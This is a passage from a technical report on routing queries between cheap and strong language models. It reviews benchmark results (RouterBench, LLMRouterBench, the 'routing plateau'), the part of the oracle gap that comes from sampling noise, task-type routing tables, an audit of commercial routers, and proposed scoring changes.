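Published savings for agents may therefore be too high. ReDAct counts every input token at full price, which overstates the cost of using the strong model alone. Zhou and colleagues could not observe how often providers' caches were used, so they treat their dollar figures as secondary.

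An operator can include the cost of rereading the history in the price of deferring, which makes the controller less likely to switch as the history grows. Staying with the strong model for several steps after a switch may also be worthwhile, because its history is then stored and each further step costs 1.6 cents instead of 8.6.

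## How learned routers perform in tests

A fair test compares a router with two baselines, a random router at the same cost and the best fixed choice of model, and uses the oracle router as an upper bound. It needs both baselines because a router can clearly beat random deferral and still do little better than sending everything to the strong model, as the hypothetical router in the first section did.

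All routers in a test should also choose among the same models, train on the same queries and be scored on the same new ones. To arrange this, researchers usually run every model once on every query and store the graded answers. Anyone can then score a new router by looking up the results of the models it picks, without paying for more model calls.

Later benchmarks followed the pattern of RouterBench (2024), which stores answers from 11 models to about 36,000 queries. Chen (2026) recomputed its main figures in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* and found that the best single model, a version of GPT-4, scored 85.4% and the oracle 96.4%. The benchmark's own routers closed little of that gap. Wang and colleagues point out that none of them beat a "zero router", which picks at random between models that offer the best accuracy for their price.

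### LLMRouterBench

The models in RouterBench are now obsolete. *LLMRouterBench*, from January 2026, uses 33 newer ones and contains about 390,000 graded answers to questions from 21 datasets. One part measures only accuracy, using 20 small models of around 7 billion parameters. The other measures both accuracy and cost, using 13 leading models of the time, such as GPT-5. *LLMRouterBench* tested ten routing methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter.

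Among the small models, the leading routers performed about equally well. Chen reports that they averaged 71–72%, compared with 91.6% for the oracle. One of them, Avengers, is essentially a k-means partition and needs no neural-network training. The leading routers also scored close to a rule that picks the best model for each dataset, which suggests they had mainly learned to distinguish broad kinds of question, such as mathematics and code.

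With the larger models, several recent methods, including OpenRouter, failed to beat the best single model or reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The scoring favored the routers, because it measured gains at each router's most accurate setting and savings at its cheapest adequate setting.

The benchmark's random router is a weak baseline, though, and the zero router is harder to beat. The random router picks any model in the pool with equal probability, whatever the price, so a router can beat it just by avoiding bad models.

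*LLMRouterBench* attributes much of the remaining gap to "model-recall failure", in which routers miss the one or two models that would have been right. On the 410 test queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, the Avengers router was right 24.6% of the time. A random pick would be right at most 15% of the time, so the router did only somewhat better than chance on these queries.

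### The routing plateau

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. They combined the methods with six text encoders and tuned each combination on separate validation queries. Many very different methods reached almost the same accuracy, far below the oracle's, a result they call the "routing plateau".

In the table, a query counts as hard if at most three models answered it correctly. For the largest pool, the limit is about 30% of the models. Lu and colleagues built the Nine-by-30k benchmark themselves.

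| Benchmark | Models | Spread of the top five methods (points) | Best method's gap to the oracle (points) | Hard queries | Share of the gap from hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 0.04 | 11.3 | 13% | 64% |
| SPROUT | 13 | 0.21 | 11.1 | 9% | 53% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 0.23 | 12.7 | 16% | 68% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 0.07 | 14.3 | 14% | 65% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 0.52 | 30.5 | 43% | 81% |

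The top five methods differ by 0.22 points on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. These figures are averages over encoders. With the best encoder for each benchmark, the gap to the oracle was still 10.6 to 29.4 points.

The paper's figures imply that the best routers beat the best single model by only about 0.1 points on RouterBench, but by about 7 points on EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, although the oracle's lead was also by far the largest on EmbedLLM.

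Lu and colleagues suspect that routers learn which models are good in general but not which will succeed on a particular query, a problem they call a "correctness-prediction bottleneck". The routers they examined chose much the same mix of models for hard queries as for all queries, and favoured the model with the best overall record, although right answers to the hard queries were spread more evenly across the pool.

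On Nine-by-30k, when two routers picked different models, exactly one of them was right about 14.5% of the time. Those wins were split nearly evenly between the two routers, with a typical net difference of 1.1 points. Lu and colleagues also measured how often a router ranks a correct model above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The simple nearest-neighbour router scored 66.5%, and the learned routers scored 63.7–66.7%.

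Better training helped a little. Using thirteen times as much data, fine-tuning the encoder and switching to a larger one together improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 points, with a range of 0.31 to 2.13. The routers were still an average of 13.3 points below the oracle.

The diagnosis is plausible, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hard queries would account for much of the gap under almost any router, because they are defined as queries where most model choices give a wrong answer but the oracle can still be right. Cancelling wins would also appear if the two chosen models were equally likely to be right and chance decided between them, which would leave nothing for a better router to predict.

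The failure of 21 methods doesn't show that the task is impossible either, because, as Shihab and colleagues note, a router's failure shows only the limits of its own inputs and learning method. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's answer, which would make them more like the cascades described earlier.

### Why a pair may differ

These figures may not apply to a router with one cheap and one strong model, because an oracle over nine models is right whenever any of the nine is. In the two-model running example, the oracle beats the strong model by only five points, so even a perfect router would look unimpressive if judged only on accuracy.

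The main results of the plateau study also leave out price, although people usually pair a cheap model with a strong one to save money. If price is ignored and the strong model is better on nearly every kind of query, a good router always defers. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with costs included and found that the leading methods again performed similarly, but they still used pools of nine or more models.

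Hybrid LLM, the only method in the study that this report has described as a router for a single pair of models, came last on all five benchmarks. This result is weak evidence about its value for a pair. Its accuracy was identical with all six encoders, so the tested version probably did not use their output.

### How much of the oracle gap is luck?

As the section on the quality gap showed, grading one answer per query gives the oracle credit for luck. The effect can be much larger with many models. Chen gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a query correctly. If their errors are independent, at least one is right with probability

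1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A router must choose a model before seeing any answers, so it can be right only 10% of the time, whichever model it picks. It cannot gain the other 55 points of the oracle's score.

Chen uses this to divide the gap into two parts. Let p_m be model m's probability of answering a query correctly. The highest score a router can expect on that query is the largest p_m. Averaged over all queries,

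oracle − router = (oracle − largest p_m) + (largest p_m − router).

The first part is label noise, which comes from grading one answer per model. The second is specialist advantage, which a router could capture if it knew every probability.

With only two models, the noise on a query is easy to calculate. If their errors are independent and their probabilities are p and q, with q the larger, the oracle expects to score q + (1 − q)p, so the noise is

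(1 − q) · p.

With two models, noise can add at most 0.25 to the oracle's score, which happens when each model has a 50% chance of being right. It adds nothing if the strong model is certain to be right or the cheap one is certain to be wrong. But in a large pool of equally weak models, nearly all of the oracle's score can be noise.

Chen measured the noise using 30 answers per question from each of 11 open models. Assuming independent errors, Chen estimated it at 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. Smaller pools did not always have less noise. On the science questions, the worst selection of six models had 9.6 points of noise, presumably because it left out the most reliable models. The models are not current, and the figures have no confidence intervals. Chen's November companion report, *When Strong Reasoners Join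 the Pool* (2026), also found small amounts of this noise for current reasoning models.

As a rough guide, noise of 3.5 to 5.1 points would explain about a fifth to a quarter of the 20-point gap on *LLMRouterBench*. That benchmark sampled one answer per model with some randomness, but its pool is different, and the stored answers are not enough to determine the true share.

Routers may not be able to close the rest of the gap. Closing it would require knowing each model's chance of success on each query, and according to Chen's revised paper, nobody has proved that this can be learned. Predicting those chances may take more information than a small router can get from the query's text.

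Sampling noise can also make models look specialised when they are not. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) studied pools of models that had received only light additional training. Noise reproduced much of the apparent gap between the oracle and the best single model, and no practical rule for combining the models gave a statistically clear improvement. More intensive training on different datasets did create specialists, and routers then gained at some thresholds.

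### A check with ten answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether noise explained the gap between the oracle and the router. They had each of their nine models answer all 5,000 test queries ten times, and counted a model as right on a query if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. With the router's score kept at 68.4%, the gap shrank from 14.3 points to 13.3, so 93% of it remained.

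This result seems to conflict with Chen's argument only because a majority vote measures something else. Suppose five models each have an independent 60% chance of answering a query correctly. If each answers once, at least one is right about 99% of the time, which is the oracle's score. If each answers ten times, at least one model gets a majority right, also about 99% of the time. But no router can be right more than 60% of the time. The majority-vote check would therefore find no noise, even though 39 points of the oracle's score are luck.

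The vote can also err in the other direction, since a model that is right 40% of the time will usually count as wrong even though a router could gain from using it. The 93% figure rules out rare lucky guesses as the main explanation for the gap, because most of the gap involves models that usually get the query right, but it doesn't establish that a router could capture that much of the gap.

The same ten answers could give a better estimate. For each query, one could pick the model with the most correct answers among its first five, then score that model on its other five, so that luck in the first five would not inflate the score.

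### How much of it is task type?

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) asked which kinds of question make up the routing gap. Fourteen recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each answered 294 questions twice. The questions covered seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi.

Although both runs used settings meant to make the models deterministic, 5.4% of the results changed between right and wrong. To limit the effect of these changes, Lee counted a question as solved only if the model got it right both times. The best single model solved 245 questions. Routing could add at most 29 more, the number that the best model missed but at least one other model solved.

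| Rule | Extra questions solved |
|---|---|
| One model per task type | 21 |
| One model per task type and language | 23 |
| Oracle | 29 |

A fixed table recovered 72% of the gap without analyzing individual questions. Lee's preferred table solved 262 questions for $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model. If that result also held for new questions, a learned per-query router could improve on it very little.

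However, Lee chose the best model for each task type and scored the table on the same 294 questions. Picking the best of 14 models for each of seven task types will produce some improvement by luck. By a rough calculation, if all 14 models were equally good, variation between runs alone would make such a table score about 8 questions higher than the best single model in one run. Luck in which questions were included would add to that. All questions of one type also came from a single source, so the result partly reflects differences between datasets rather than task types.

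The larger test by Lu and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they grouped Nine-by-30k by broad domain, the best router still trailed the oracle by 6.5 points on mathematics and by 15.6 on reading and question answering. These domains are broader than Lee's task types, but the routers could have learned finer distinctions from their 23,000 training queries. Recognizing the kind of question probably explains most of the gains routers already make and a smaller share of their remaining gap to the oracle.

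Lee's results also show a problem with using the best fixed choice as a baseline. Five different models came first, depending on the scoring rule and the language. The winner under the main rule led by one question, but its own score differed by three between two runs (249 and 252). With a test this small, a router can appear to beat the best fixed choice only because the tester picked a different model as the winner.

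### An audit of commercial routers

Academic benchmarks mostly test published methods. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues instead tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, using the 800 queries from the earlier experiments with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. They recorded which model each router picked, then ran and graded that model themselves, so all accuracies and costs came from the same procedure.

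The baseline picks randomly between Gemini and Opus, in the proportion that matches the router's average cost. The last column shows how many percentage points each router was above or below the baseline.

| Router | Settings | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto | 3 | $43–69 | 76.1–78.5% | −5.5 to −3.3 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta | 3 | $10–57 | 72.5–79.8% | −8.8 to −2.0 |
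| Azure Model Router | 2 | $16–52 | 72.8–79.3% | −8.4 to −2.2 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | $23–27 | 72.5–77.2% | −8.8 to −4.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | $115–120 | 80.6–81.1% | −1.8 to −1.4 |
| OrcaRouter | 1 | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 |

No setting beat the random router, and only the vLLM router was within the margin of error of it. The vLLM router had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had set it up with their own training data and question categories.

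The baseline pair of models was very well chosen. At $10 per 1,000 queries, the random router sends almost every query to Gemini 3.7 Flash and scores 81.2%, higher than any commercial router scored at any price. So the comparison largely measures the benefit of using that model, which Google had released less than two weeks before the tests and which some of the routers did not offer yet.

Wang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing those routers with a random choice between two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the 14 settings were then within the margin of error of their baseline, and the other nine were still worse. This comparison is fairer, and the routers still did poorly. However, both pairs were chosen with knowledge of how 26 models perform, and a customer choosing two models without that knowledge might do worse than the random router did here.

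Some of the products also have other aims. OpenRouter's routers favour models that are popular for a type of task, and the vLLM router optimises only for accuracy. Nadir's customers choose the models themselves. All six products received plain text without descriptions of available tools, and the queries were English benchmark questions, which may not resemble the queries a customer sends.

Wang and colleagues work at a company, Fastino Labs, and built their own router for the study. This is a reason for some caution about their audit of other companies' products, but their own router, described earlier, did not beat random choice either.

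### Three habits of commercial routers

The audit also measured whether the routers sent harder queries to more capable models, using Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Across pairs of queries, gamma is +1 if the harder query always goes to the more capable model, −1 if it always goes to the less capable one, and 0 if there is no relation. No commercial setting scored above +0.20, and several were slightly negative. Wang and colleagues call this "difficulty blindness".

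Another pattern is "length reversal", in which routers tend to send queries that need long answers to cheaper models, even though these queries tend to be harder (the gamma between length and difficulty is +0.52). This reversal was statistically significant in five of the 14 settings.

Most of the routers also routed by source, sending nearly all the questions from a given dataset to the same model, however much those questions varied in difficulty. Some of this is reasonable, because datasets differ in average difficulty, and even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty would favour certain models for certain datasets. But most commercial routers did it far more than such a router would.

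The first two habits may be reasonable, because the gain from deferring is largest on moderately hard queries (see the section on the quality gap) and short answers make deferral cheaper. With GPT-OSS-20B as the cheap model, deferring the hardest fifth of queries instead of the fifth with the shortest answers added only 1.6 points of accuracy, at more than 60 times the cost. But these habits do not explain why the commercial routers did worse than random choice at the same cost, since a router that exploited them well should have done better.

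### What should a router be rewarded for?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard way of scoring routers is wrong, and propose three changes. The most contentious is to reward a router for sending hard queries to the strong model, whether or not that model answers them correctly. They define a hard query as one that at least half of the 26 models fail. Accuracy and cost would count only on the remaining queries.

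They argue that users would want the more capable model to try. Someone who learned that a cheap model had failed on a difficult question would probably ask the strong one next. Grading answers as right or wrong also hides differences between failed answers. A strong model's failed proof may contain most of the right steps, and its failed program may need only one correction, while the cheap model's attempt is useless.

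However, the operator pays for those attempts, and hard queries tend to have the longest and most expensive answers. The proposed score does not count that cost. It also rewards the decision to defer rather than the result, so a router gets full credit for deferring a hard query that the cheap model would have answered correctly. A strong model's wrong answer could even do more harm than a cheap model's, if it is more convincing.

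In terms of the deferral loss, the two sides disagree about how much a better failed answer is worth. Suppose both models will fail a query, but the strong model's answer is worth v more than the cheap one's, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. A router should then defer if v exceeds the price of deferring, which is 0.09 in the running example. The proposal in effect assumes that v exceeds this price on nearly every hard query. An operator could check this by asking users or experts to compare failed answers from the two models. Wang and colleagues think partial credit is too difficult to assign, and they describe this change as optional, for readers who share their judgement.

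The next proposal is to charge every answer from a model at that model's average cost, so that routers gain nothing by deferring queries with short answers. This makes test results depend less on the mix of answer lengths. When Wang and colleagues counted actual costs, routing by source beat random choice at the two lowest budgets, but it at best tied with random choice when they used averages. Operators still pay actual costs, so a router that can predict which answers will be short saves them money. Average costs are useful for testing whether a router can recognise difficult queries, but not for deciding whether to buy it.

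The case is stronger for the last change, which is to measure how well a router predicts difficulty within each dataset instead of across all of them. If the mathematics questions in the training data happen to be hard, a router may learn to send all mathematics to the strong model, including simple sums. A score across datasets would not reveal this if the mathematics questions in the test were just as hard. The type of question is still a legitimate signal if it predicts how much the strong model improves answers in real traffic, as language did in the tests by Hossen and colleagues.

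Wang and colleagues' router does better by these standards than by the usual ones. On types of task it had seen in training, it sent more of the hard queries to Opus than a random router did at nearly every budget. On unfamiliar types, its advantage was mostly within the margin of error. Ten times as much training data did not improve its ranking of queries within unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that a query's text may contain little information about its difficulty.
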